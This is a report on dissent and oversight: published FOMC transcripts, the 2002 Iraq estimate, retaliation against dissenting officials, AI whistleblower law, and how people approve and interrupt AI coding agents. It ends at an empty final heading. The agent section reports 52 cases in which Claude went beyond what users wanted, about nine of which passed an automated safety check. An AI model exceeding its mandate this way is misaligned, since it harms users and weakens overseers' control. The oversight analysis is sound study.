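### What publishing the transcripts did

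The Fed's staff had taped FOMC meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Most members thought the staff then erased the tapes and kept no other record. In October 1993 they learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. Under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to publish the existing transcripts with a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for future meetings. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said when they expected publication.

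Greenspan had warned that publication would make members afraid to try out half-formed ideas. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, tested this by recording whether each member spoke against Greenspan's proposal in meetings from 1989 to 1997. Members became less likely to do so after 1993, even after the researchers accounted for economic conditions. Their votes, which had always been public, did not change, which is what one would expect if publication was the cause. Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, reply that the decline was small, that disagreement with Greenspan was already low, and that more moderate members had joined the committee.

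Publication could also improve a discussion. In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) looked for two opposing effects. People who know that others will read their words may prepare better (discipline), but they may also avoid standing out in case they turn out to be wrong (conformity). Both effects should be strongest among newer members, who have less of a reputation to protect them. They therefore followed the 19 people on the committee in 1993 from four years before the change to four years after it, and compared how newer and more experienced members responded. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected everyone equally, such as a recession.

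The committee first discusses the economy, using material that members have prepared, and then debates what to do about interest rates. The table shows how much more the behaviour of a newcomer changed than that of a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993:

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Debate on interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
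| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Estimated chance of not voicing dissent | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newer members brought more data to the first discussion and raised a wider range of topics. In the second, they asked fewer questions, made fewer but longer statements, and kept closer to what others were discussing. The effect on dissent was modest, and the researchers estimated it statistically from the topics members talked about. When they instead used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of disagreement, the difference between newer and longer-serving members was not statistically significant.

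Hansen and colleagues weighed discipline against conformity by measuring how much other members took up each speaker's topics. Newer members gained influence after 1993, especially over Greenspan, which suggests that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. But a colleague can take up a topic without learning anything useful about it, so the measure does not show that the committee set better interest rates.

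Gardner and Woolley counted sentences containing words associated with reasoning over a longer period, 1978 to 2007. The share of such sentences rose from 14.3% before the transcripts were published to 18.6% after. However, most of the rise began when Greenspan became chair in 1987, and publication had no significant effect once they accounted for leadership and other factors. A chair who encourages argument may therefore matter more than whether transcripts are published.

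### Names in the Swedish minutes

In 2007, Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, began naming speakers in the minutes it published about ten days after each meeting. In *The effect of increased transparency on an individualistic monetary policy committee*, Apel, Blix Grimaldi and colleagues (2026) compared 59 meetings before the change with 66 after it. After the change, members put more effort into explaining their views, interacted less with each other and referred more often to what they had said before.

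Consistency might mean that a member thought harder before taking a position, or that they were reluctant to abandon it in public when new evidence arrived. The Swedish study also could not identify speakers in the older minutes, so it compared whole meetings rather than individuals. The Riksbank had begun publishing a forecast of its own interest rate a few months before the minutes began naming speakers, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of naming them.

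The Bank of England has tried to combine private discussion with published opinions. Its committee spends the first day in free discussion, and the bank publishes no transcript of it. On the second day members read out prepared explanations of their positions, and the bank releases that transcript after eight years. Since November 2025 the minutes have also included a statement from each member, so readers no longer have to wait to learn the reasons for a dissent. People who review AI decisions could likewise discuss a difficult case in private before each writes down a decision and the reasons for it.

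### The Iraq estimate of October 2002

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, US senators asked the intelligence agencies for a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. The agencies finished it in about three weeks. Most judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR), an office of analysts separate from the Dissent Channel, wrote that the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case". The other agencies also believed that Iraq wanted certain aluminium tubes for enriching uranium, but INR and the Energy Department doubted it.

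INR's main dissent was fairly prominent, with its own passage at the end of the key judgements. Another dissent, which called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious", was easy to miss because it appeared about 60 pages away from the discussion of uranium, as the Senate Intelligence Committee found in its 2004 inquiry. The public version of the estimate left out INR's alternative view and said only that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, without explaining who those specialists were or why their opinion might deserve weight.

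Few of the people making the decision seem to have read the full document. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had read beyond the five-page summary. In July 2003 a White House official told reporters that President Bush and his national security adviser had not read the footnotes. Congress authorised the war in October 2002, and Bush repeated the claim about African uranium in his State of the Union address the following January.

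Senator Bob Graham, who chaired the Intelligence Committee, voted against the war and later wrote that the disagreements in the classified estimate had contributed to his doubts. After the invasion, US inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. INR had been right about that, although like the other agencies it had believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Because INR had written down its reasons, investigators could see which evidence had justified doubt before the war.

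An AI review system could easily repeat the mistake over uranium. If an overseer sees "approved" on her screen and the minority's reasons are in an attached file, she probably won't open the file. The company should put the objection beside the specific claim it disputes, and keep it there when someone shortens the report for senior managers.

### What majority labels leave out

AI developers often pay several people to answer the same question, such as whether a comment is abusive or which of two responses is better. The developers commonly keep only the majority's answer. If three raters call a comment harmless and two call it a threat, the comment goes into the training data as "harmless", just as it would if all five had agreed.

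*Jury Learning* (Gordon et al., 2022) proposes an alternative. Its system learns to predict how each rater would judge a comment, using the comment's text, the rater's past answers and information about the groups the rater belongs to. The user then chooses the make-up of a jury. For example, a website might want more jurors from groups that are often harassed. The system draws jurors to match that make-up, predicts their individual judgements and combines them into a verdict. In the researchers' study, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

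Jury learning makes someone choose openly whose views count, whereas a majority label depends on who happened to rate the comment. But the jurors' verdicts are predictions, and the system could misrepresent people whose views appear rarely in its training data. Jury learning can't replace asking a real reviewer why she objects.

More recently, researchers have tried to preserve disagreement in the data and test whether models can reproduce it. The 2025 edition of Learning With Disagreements, a competition for language researchers, asked entrants to predict either the spread of people's answers or the answers of particular raters. One of its datasets came from a project in which raters explained their labels and later judged whether those explanations were valid. With these written reasons, the researchers could treat a label as a mistake if the rater no longer accepted her own reason, and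 as evidence of real disagreement if she still did.

Language models are not yet a reliable substitute for this record. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni et al., 2025) found that models struggled to predict where people would disagree, and that a kind of training that improves reasoning on problems with one right answer made them worse at it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2025) found that standard reward models, which score answers during training, often failed to distinguish cases where raters disagreed from cases where they agreed. An AI system trained on such scores could learn to be confident about questions on which people are split.

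### Five reviewers and one approval

Suppose five reviewers vote on each action an agent proposes, and the company approves it if at least three agree. As with the sincere colleague in the discussion of devil's advocates, each reviewer objects to 60% of wrong actions and 10% of correct ones, and 5% of all actions are wrong. If the reviewers judge independently, 10,000 actions would produce these approvals, rounded to whole numbers:

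| What the record shows | Approvals | Wrong approvals | Chance that an approval is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved 5–0 | 5,615 | 5 | 0.1% |
| Approved 4–1 | 3,155 | 38 | 1.2% |
| Approved 3–2 | 808 | 115 | 14.3% |
| "Approved", with no vote count | 9,577 | 159 | 1.7% |

An overseer who sees only "approved" should put the chance that the action is wrong at 1.7%. If she knows that the vote was 3 to 2, she should put it at about 14%. The split decisions make up 8% of approvals but contain 73% of the wrong ones. If the votes are recorded, she can re-examine the 808 split decisions and have a chance to catch 115 errors, whereas she would have to check about 6,950 randomly chosen approvals to encounter as many.

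In practice the reviewers won't be fully independent. If all five read the same misleading summary from the agent, they may all approve a bad cancellation, and a 5–0 vote would deserve much less trust than the table suggests. They could also copy one another. The company can reduce copying by having them vote before seeing anyone else's answer, though this won't help if the summary is wrong.

The two dissenters' reasons could be more useful than the vote count. If their reason is "He paid under his old account number," the next overseer knows which record to open and may be able to settle the matter in a minute. If the same reason appeared in 30 split decisions, it would also suggest a fault in the agent.

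The company could record how often each reviewer's objections turn out to be right, but it should interpret the results carefully. Like the sincere colleague, each reviewer would be right in only 24% of her objections, and a manager might conclude that she is a nuisance, even though she catches 60% of the agent's errors. If she expects that reaction, she has a good reason to vote with the majority. Meta's Oversight Board avoids part of this problem by publishing minority views without names. The telephone company could also withhold names from most readers, while letting someone other than the reviewer's manager compare her objections with what later happened.

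## Retaliation and the protection of people who object

An overseer who objects can lose her job, but most retaliation is milder. A manager can mark down her appraisal, leave her out of meetings, give the interesting work to someone else or refuse to send her to a conference. This kind of retaliation is harder to see because managers also do these things for ordinary reasons.

Raymond Gallucci, a scientist at the NRC, filed three differing professional opinions. In a 2017 letter to The Washington Post, he wrote that managers had since left him off projects on which he was the agency's leading expert, and had refused to support his attendance at conferences that colleagues with smaller roles went to. Van Schooten and Schwellenbach report that he complained to the agency's inspector general about one refused trip as possible retaliation. The inspector general declined to investigate, and Gallucci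 retired in 2018. He may well have been right, but travel budgets are limited, and that could also explain the refusal.

Retaliation can be obvious across a group and still impossible to prove in any one case. Suppose an agency turns down 30% of promotion candidates who have never objected and 50% of equally good candidates who have. Out of every 100 objectors, 50 are turned down, but 30 of them would have been turned down anyway. The other 20 lost the promotion because they objected, so the chance that this happened to any one of the 50 is 20/50, or 40%. If each had to prove from these figures that retaliation was more likely than not, all 50 would lose their cases.

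The State Department's career system makes this kind of retaliation easy. The department dismisses diplomats who aren't promoted within a set time. Promotion can depend on good assignments, and diplomats have described the competition for those as opaque and subjective. A reputation for making trouble can therefore end a career without anyone mentioning the dissent. Joseph Cassidy, the diplomat who challenged the embassy's strategy in Iraq, admitted advising a colleague not to use the Dissent Channel unless "this is the issue of her career".

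### Confirmed retaliation at the State Department

The labour officer Arthur Purcell sent many dissent messages from Melbourne criticising the Australian government at a time when this was politically inconvenient. In 1978 a State Department board that hears employment disputes found that an ambassador had retaliated against Purcell for using the dissent channel, and that Purcell had retired under pressure. The board removed several poor ratings from his file. It imposed no penalty on the ambassador, who stayed in office for another three years.

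In 1994 two diplomats at the US embassy in Dublin used the State Department's Dissent Channel to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin, the political arm of the Provisional Irish Republican Army, which had not yet disarmed. Their ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, supported the visa and retaliated against them. The department's inspector general confirmed the retaliation, and in 1996 the Secretary of State formally reprimanded her. Smith, a sister of President Kennedy, kept her job, and the department never published the inspector general's report.

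An ambassador who knew about both cases would have had little reason to fear the consequences of retaliating, and a diplomat would have learned that even winning takes a long time and may come too late to save a career.

There may have been many more cases. The inspector general doesn't separately count retaliation complaints that involve the Dissent Channel. The office told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach in 2020 that the two most recent such complaints, from 2014 and 2015, were not substantiated. People who suffer retaliation may also decide not to complain. Bethany Milton, the main author of the 2017 dissent against the travel ban, said she never felt any retaliation, but she knew one person who she believed had, and who retired quietly instead of fighting.

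Diplomats also had reason to worry about who would read their messages. Brian Hook oversaw the channel in 2017, the first year of the Trump administration, and dissent messages had to go to his office. In 2019 the inspector general found that he had removed a career employee from her job for political reasons, though the case did not involve a dissent message. Hook denied doing anything improper, and the department did not publicly discipline him.

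### What the nuclear regulator's surveys found

The NRC has asked its staff about retaliation, and the results look alarming:

| Survey | Number who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who filed differing professional opinions, 2016 | Unknown | 100% reported negative consequences |
| People who filed non-concurrences, 2013 | Unknown | 75% reported a worse performance rating as a result |
| All staff, 2015 | Not given, but nearly 80% of staff typically respond | 68% said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation |

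The 100% figure could describe very few people. For *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) obtained censored and uncensored copies of an internal NRC study containing the results. From the percentages, he worked out that about nine people who had filed differing professional opinions probably answered an earlier survey in 2013. He could not do the same for 2016 because every result was 0% or 100%, which a single respondent would also produce. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the NRC, says more than one filer told him privately that they had reported negative consequences. The 75% figure for non-concurrences could likewise mean three people out of four.

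The surveys of filers were also voluntary, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The NRC told Utility Dive, a trade news site, that it had censored some of the figures to protect the privacy of a small group who had answered in confidence. That is a reasonable concern, though Lochbaum points out that the percentages don't identify anyone.

The staff-wide survey is much better evidence, but it measures fear of retaliation, not retaliation itself. In that survey, 68% felt they could raise any concern and 77% said it was safe to speak up at the agency. One in five said they had heard of someone who got a negative reaction in the past year after raising a differing view, though several of them could have heard about the same person.

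None of these surveys proves that retaliation happened. The NRC study, written by someone who used to run both dissent processes, drew on consultations with the inspector general, the staff union and several other offices. It found that there may have been five reports of reprisal in three years, though a report is only an allegation. At about 18 objections a year, that would be about one report for every 11 objections if all five came from filers, but some may have come from people who raised concerns in other ways.

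Perceived retaliation still matters because people decide whether to object based on what they expect to happen. In an NRC survey published in 2014, 36% of staff believed that filing a differing professional opinion did not harm a career, 18% thought it did, and 46% were unsure. Troy Pruett, a director in one of the agency's regional offices, filed two objections himself and complained in 2017 about executives who said that differing professional opinions "are nuclear bombs".

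### Open letters by federal staff in 2025

In the summer of 2025, staff at several US agencies signed public letters criticising the Trump administration. Their cases show how differently agencies can treat people for doing almost the same thing. These cases aren't evidence about how well the formal channels protect people, because the letters went outside those channels.

On 30 June 2025, staff at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent a "Declaration of Dissent" to the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, and posted it online. They accused his leadership of disregarding science and intimidating staff. The next day, the director of the agency's ethics office wrote that the signers were "simply exercising their first amendment rights". On 2 July an EPA employment lawyer, Nate Nichols, advised against any action that could look retaliatory, because the letter was probably protected speech. On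 3 July the agency put about 140 to 150 signers on leave. Bogardus (2026) published Nichols's advice in *Trump EPA punished dissenters despite 'legal risk' warning* after the agency released it, apparently by accident.

The agency searched signers' computers and email accounts and made them answer a survey on whether they had used government resources to view or sign the letter. It later dismissed some of them and suspended others. The staff union estimates that the EPA removed nine permanent employees and six on probation, and suspended more than 50 without pay for two weeks. In a letter published by Senator Murray's office (2026), 22 senators give higher figures, saying the agency dismissed 20 people, seven of them on probation, and suspended the rest. The senators also say the investigation produced no valid case, so the agency resorted to a vague charge of "conduct unbecoming".

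The EPA says it can't do its job without "zero tolerance" for staff who undermine or misrepresent the administration's agenda. This argument has some merit, since voters choose a government partly for its policies and can expect civil servants to carry them out. But the signers were criticising those policies, not refusing to carry them out. The agency also says that Nichols gave only preliminary advice about the risk of a lawsuit and did not predict that the agency would lose. Borst (2026) reports in *Democrats accuse Zeldin of misleading them over fired dissenters* that Zeldin told Congress he had "acted on the advice of counsel". He may have received other advice, and House Democrats have demanded the documents.

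Other agencies were much milder. PEER's *EPA Alone Pursues Discipline Against Federal Workers Who Signed Dissent Letter* (2026) reports that NASA and the National Science Foundation disciplined nobody. The National Institutes of Health put one signer on paid leave for about six months, then reinstated them. The Federal Emergency Management Agency put more than a dozen on paid leave for eight months, then brought them back. Even on full pay, spending that long not knowing whether you still have a career is a punishment. PEER is a campaign group that represents some of the dismissed EPA staff, so it has an interest in making the EPA look unusual.

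The EPA signers' cases are moving slowly, and none appears to have produced a ruling yet. Six dismissed employees appealed in December 2025 to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears disputes over federal jobs, according to Bloomberg Government's *Fired EPA Employees File First Amendment Challenges at MSPB* (2025). By April 2026, staff had filed 15 complaints with the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation against federal employees. On 30 June 2026, seven more former employees sued in two federal courts, as SEJ's *Seven Former EPA Workers File Lawsuits Alleging Unjust Firings* (2026) reports. They say the agency chose to fire them because they had fewer job protections than other signers.

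The people who signed the EPA letter may have a better constitutional argument than someone who files a formal dissent. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. The signers wrote in their own time and as private citizens, but an NRC engineer who files an objection through the agency's procedure may not be able to make that argument.

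Whistleblower law doesn't clearly protect people who object to a policy, because it mainly covers those who report lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or danger. Objectors have to show that the policy's impropriety is not "debatable among reasonable people", which is hard to do for most contested policies. The Office of Special Counsel told Van Schooten and Schwellenbach in 2018 that nobody had tested whether the law protects the use of a dissent channel.

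### Who has the final say on retaliation

Until August 2026, a diplomat who suffered retaliation could go to the Foreign Service Grievance Board, whose members come from outside the State Department. The board could order the department to correct a personnel record, restore lost pay or reinstate someone it had dismissed, even if the Secretary of State disagreed.

On 20 August the Justice Department decided that this power was unconstitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of the Foreign Service Grievance Board's Oversight Authority* (2026) argues that officials who exercise executive power must answer to someone accountable to the president. The Secretary could remove board members only for reasons such as corruption or neglect of duty, and nobody else in the executive branch could reverse their decisions. Under the opinion, the board can therefore still hear cases, but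 the Secretary can reject its conclusions.

AFSA, the diplomats' professional association and union, says this turns the board into an advisory body, which seems right. The constitutional argument has some force, since voters can't hold anyone responsible for a decision that no elected official can change. But in a dispute over dissent, the final decision then belongs to the person whose policy the diplomat may have challenged. In October AFSA also complained that the foreign affairs agencies had appointed new board members without the union approval the law requires.

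Other federal staff are losing access to independent review too. Wagner (2026) reports in *OPM finalizes rules expanding its power over RIFs, employee appeals* that new rules move several kinds of appeal from the Merit Systems Protection Board to the government's own personnel office.

A private company does not face this constitutional problem. It can agree by contract to let an outside arbitrator decide retaliation claims and to accept the result. The telephone company could promise this to the people who oversee its agent, although it would have to give up some control over its own staff.

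### Warnings from inside AI companies

Staff at AI companies oversee the most capable systems and often see problems before outsiders do, but they may have a lot of money to lose. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from ever criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so. It also released most former staff from the agreements.

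The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was inadequate because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop using agreements that prevent criticism of risks, and to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also wanted protection for people who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

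A dismissal at OpenAI that spring shows how hard it can be for outsiders to judge whether someone was dismissed for raising concerns. The company dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had sent board members a memo warning that its security was too weak. He says that OpenAI accused him of sharing a document with outside researchers, but also told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI said that his security concerns did not lead to his dismissal.

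### The laws that now cover AI staff

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written partly to protect such staff. It applies to companies that train AI models using very large amounts of computing power. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office launched a tool that staff can use to report suspected breaches of the AI Act by companies that provide general-purpose models. They can answer follow-up questions while staying anonymous. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

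| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Breaches of the EU laws it covers, including the AI Act |
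| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can act on it | The company or public authorities, and the public in some circumstances |
| What the employer must prove | That it would have acted anyway, once the employee shows that the report contributed | That it had justified reasons, once the employee shows a report and later harm |
| What happens if the employee wins | Court orders and legal fees | Compensation, with penalties for retaliators set by each country |

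SB 53 is narrow. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer who happens to discover such a danger while working on something else might not count as a covered employee. The law also doesn't help the telephone company's overseer, because her employer doesn't train large models and her concern is a customer's phone line. Other whistleblower laws might protect her if the cancellations are illegal, but probably not if they are wrong but legal.

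SB 53 also requires the larger AI developers to give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in a report. This is more than the State Department promises its diplomats, but the law doesn't require anyone outside the company to rule on the concern.

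The EU law covers more people and more kinds of wrongdoing, but it is less useful to people who work outside Europe. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to Brussels, but she would probably struggle to use the law against an American employer who then dismissed her.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report breaches of federal law or serious dangers involving AI. Those who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court. They could win reinstatement and double their lost pay. The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to make staff give up these rights. Without such a law, an AI worker's protection depends heavily on which state she works in and whether the danger she has noticed is illegal.

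Company policies can cover some of what the law leaves out, such as concerns about legal conduct. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns that includes an anonymous hotline and bans retaliation. In the same month, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, with a route to the board if the report concerned the official in charge. It also said the company would not use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns in public. But each company writes its own policy, investigates the complaints and can change the rules. Even where retaliation is banned, dissenters can suffer for objecting. Purcell lost his career although the State Department had banned retaliation against dissenters since 1971.

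In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. SB 53's whistleblower rules would be unlikely to protect the signers, because the letter challenged the industry's direction rather than reporting hidden wrongdoing. They also could not rely on the EPA signers' First Amendment argument, since the amendment limits the government and not private employers. An older California law against punishing employees for their political activity might help them.

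Large numbers probably protect the signers better than any of these laws. A company that dismissed hundreds of researchers would damage itself and help its rivals. But the EPA put about 140 people on leave at once and then dismissed only 15 to 20 of them. An employer can frighten a large group by punishing a few of its members, and it can choose the ones it would miss least.

### How protections work and where they fail

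**Anonymity** prevents retaliation instead of repairing the damage afterwards. Government Executive's *EPA workers disciplined for dissent letter get legal aid from whistleblower groups* reports that more than 600 people eventually signed the EPA letter, most of them anonymously, and that the agency targeted those who had signed publicly. But the content of an objection can reveal who wrote it. If Gallucci was the NRC's leading expert on a subject, colleagues would easily have guessed who had written a detailed objection about it. Anonymity would be even harder for the telephone company's overseer, because the software probably records who opened the customer's account. The company would have to keep those records from her manager.

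Anonymity can also make an objection easier to dismiss. A reviewer may need to ask what the objector saw, but cannot do so through a one-way form. Systems such as the AI Office's tool avoid this problem by letting the two exchange messages without revealing the objector's name.

**A surrogate**, as at the NRC, solves the same problem by filing on the objector's behalf. The surrogate can also put the argument in their own words, so that the writing style doesn't identify the author. The surrogate must be a colleague who understands the issue, can keep a secret and is willing to be openly associated with an unpopular objection. Managers could still retaliate against the surrogate instead of the objector.

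The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tells staff about nine places where they can take a retaliation complaint. Five are inside the agency's own management or personnel system, where loyalties and career worries make inquiries unreliable. Outside investigators are supposed to be free of those pressures. The inspector general is more independent than the five internal channels, but can only recommend action and sometimes passes a complaint back to the managers it concerns.

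An inspector general can also make things worse for a person who objects. In 2012 an NRC engineer, Lawrence Criscione, sent members of Congress a report on the danger that a dam failure posed to a nuclear reactor. His superiors complained to the inspector general, who referred him to the Justice Department for possible prosecution for computer fraud. The prosecutor declined to bring a case, and Criscione kept his job. In 2018 an NRC working group recommended a neutral way to establish the facts in retaliation cases. By February 2020 the agency had put its head of personnel in charge of that process, although the personnel staff may have helped make the decisions in dispute.

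**The burden of proof** decides who loses when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with a missed promotion. In the earlier example, each disappointed objector had a 40% chance of being a victim of retaliation, and all of them lost. Under SB 53, however, once an employee shows that her objection contributed to the decision, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have made the same decision anyway. Courts don't attach a number to that phrase, but suppose it means a 75% probability. The employer can show only 60%, so it would lose all 50 cases, including the 30 in which the objection made no difference.

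Some employers will see this as unfair, and it does give an underperforming employee a reason to file an objection before her appraisal. But the employer controls the records and can protect itself by writing down its reasons at the time. The employee also has to get past the first step, which is difficult if her manager never put anything in writing. The EPA staff are unusual because they have emails showing what the agency's own lawyer thought.

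**Penalties for retaliators** are the protection that the State Department cases most clearly lacked. Correcting Purcell's file helped him a little but did not penalise the ambassador. In the filing condition, compensation reduces the harm to people who win their cases, while a penalty can make retaliation less likely. Fines on an organisation may not deter retaliation, because the manager who retaliated doesn't pay them. A manager is more likely to care about losing a bonus, a promotion or the right to supervise people.

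Organisations can also look for retaliation without waiting for complaints, by comparing what happens to objectors with what happens to similar colleagues who didn't object. In the earlier example, where the agency turns down 50% of objectors and 30% of everyone else, the agency would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. At 18 objections a year, the NRC would need at least five years to collect enough cases, and the State Department, at nine, would need ten. A company whose overseers challenge AI decisions every day could have enough objectors within one round of appraisals.

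## Approving, interrupting and overriding AI as it acts

Protection from retaliation helps an overseer only if she can act on an AI decision in time. While a system is working she has four main controls, which differ in what she sees, how long she has and what happens if she does nothing:

| Control | What the overseer sees | How long she has | If she does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each step | One proposed action | As long as she likes, while the agent waits | The action doesn't happen |
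| Watching and interrupting | A running record of the agent's work | Often less than a minute | The agent carries on |
| Overriding a recommendation | A score or suggested answer, usually with the case file | Until the decision is due | In some systems the recommendation takes effect; in others nothing happens until she decides |
| Handing the case to someone senior | The same as before, though the senior colleague may get only a summary | Until the action takes effect, unless there is a hold | The agent's plan may go ahead |

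When an AI must get approval for each step, it can't proceed just because its overseer is distracted. In practice, though, overseers choose to approve a great deal.

### Approving each step

Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026 it normally asked the user for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that this led to approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the acceptance rate at 97%.

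Most commands are harmless, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly all of them. A high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out what people do with a harmful command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

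Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, a model that classifies whether an action is safe enough to go ahead. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. The testers stopped six that it had allowed, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the total only to 943, or 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer who might lose her own database would presumably check more carefully. The experiment also counted only the dangerous commands each side caught, not the harmless ones each would have refused. And Anthropic published the results to support its commercial decision, on 14 August, to make the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. Still, the gap is so large that accounting for these problems probably wouldn't reverse it.

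Evidence from real use is weaker. Anthropic's safety systems flagged some sessions for review. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. A model graded the harm, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work from those who chose the automated check.

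In an earlier test, the automated check let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some proposed changes to a program has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

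By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off the permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for commands of this kind, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. Even if a company requires approval of every step, its staff may have quietly turned the requests off.

People seem to pay more attention when they have something worth judging. Users rejected 39% of Claude's plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests. They may have rejected plans because they preferred another method, not because they saw a danger, but they were at least reading them. Asking the telephone company's overseer to approve 5,000 cancellations one by one would invite the same reflexive clicking. She would probably do better with a daily plan that grouped them by reason. A group labelled "no payments found under current account number" might make her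 wonder whether those customers had paid under their old numbers.

### Watching and interrupting

People who use an agent a lot tend to stop approving its steps and start watching it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked this change in Claude Code. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The paper defines a turn as the work Claude does between a user's instruction and the point where it stops. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for beginners.

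Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of method, in which experienced users give the agent more freedom and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives a more skeptical account, observing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both descriptions fit the figures, since the interruption rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

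Many interruptions are not challenges either. In a sample of 500,000, about 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, the category closest to an objection. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others happened because the user already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they supply context or a correction in about 3% of turns (0.09 × 0.32).

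Experience may not cause any of this. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who didn't trust the agent may have given up before their 750th session. Anthropic also points out that its software asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may just have been adjusting the settings to suit themselves.

The time an overseer has to interrupt an agent varies widely. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The agent may finish a short turn before the overseer has understood what it is doing, while a long turn requires her to keep watching for most of an hour, even though usually nothing goes wrong.

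Human involvement also seems to fall as the work gets harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible, but a single irreversible action can do a lot of damage.

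An agent can also interrupt its own work to ask for clarification. Claude did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on the most complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. The most common reason for stopping (35%) was to offer a choice between approaches, while 11% of stops were to ask for confirmation before acting. These stops mean that the overseer doesn't have to notice every problem herself. But they help only when the agent detects its own uncertainty, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments.

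Anthropic concludes that governments should not require a human to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company sells agents and benefits when people use them with fewer pauses, but the results on approval fatigue support this part of its argument. There is less support for the idea that watching agents and interrupting them works better, because the study measured how often people interrupted but not whether they did so in time or were right to.

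The experienced users in the study had moved gradually to watching the agent, after many hours of approving its commands and seeing what it tended to get wrong. Under the new default, beginners start with an agent that runs freely, and nobody yet knows whether they will interrupt it at the right moments without that practice.

### Overriding a recommendation

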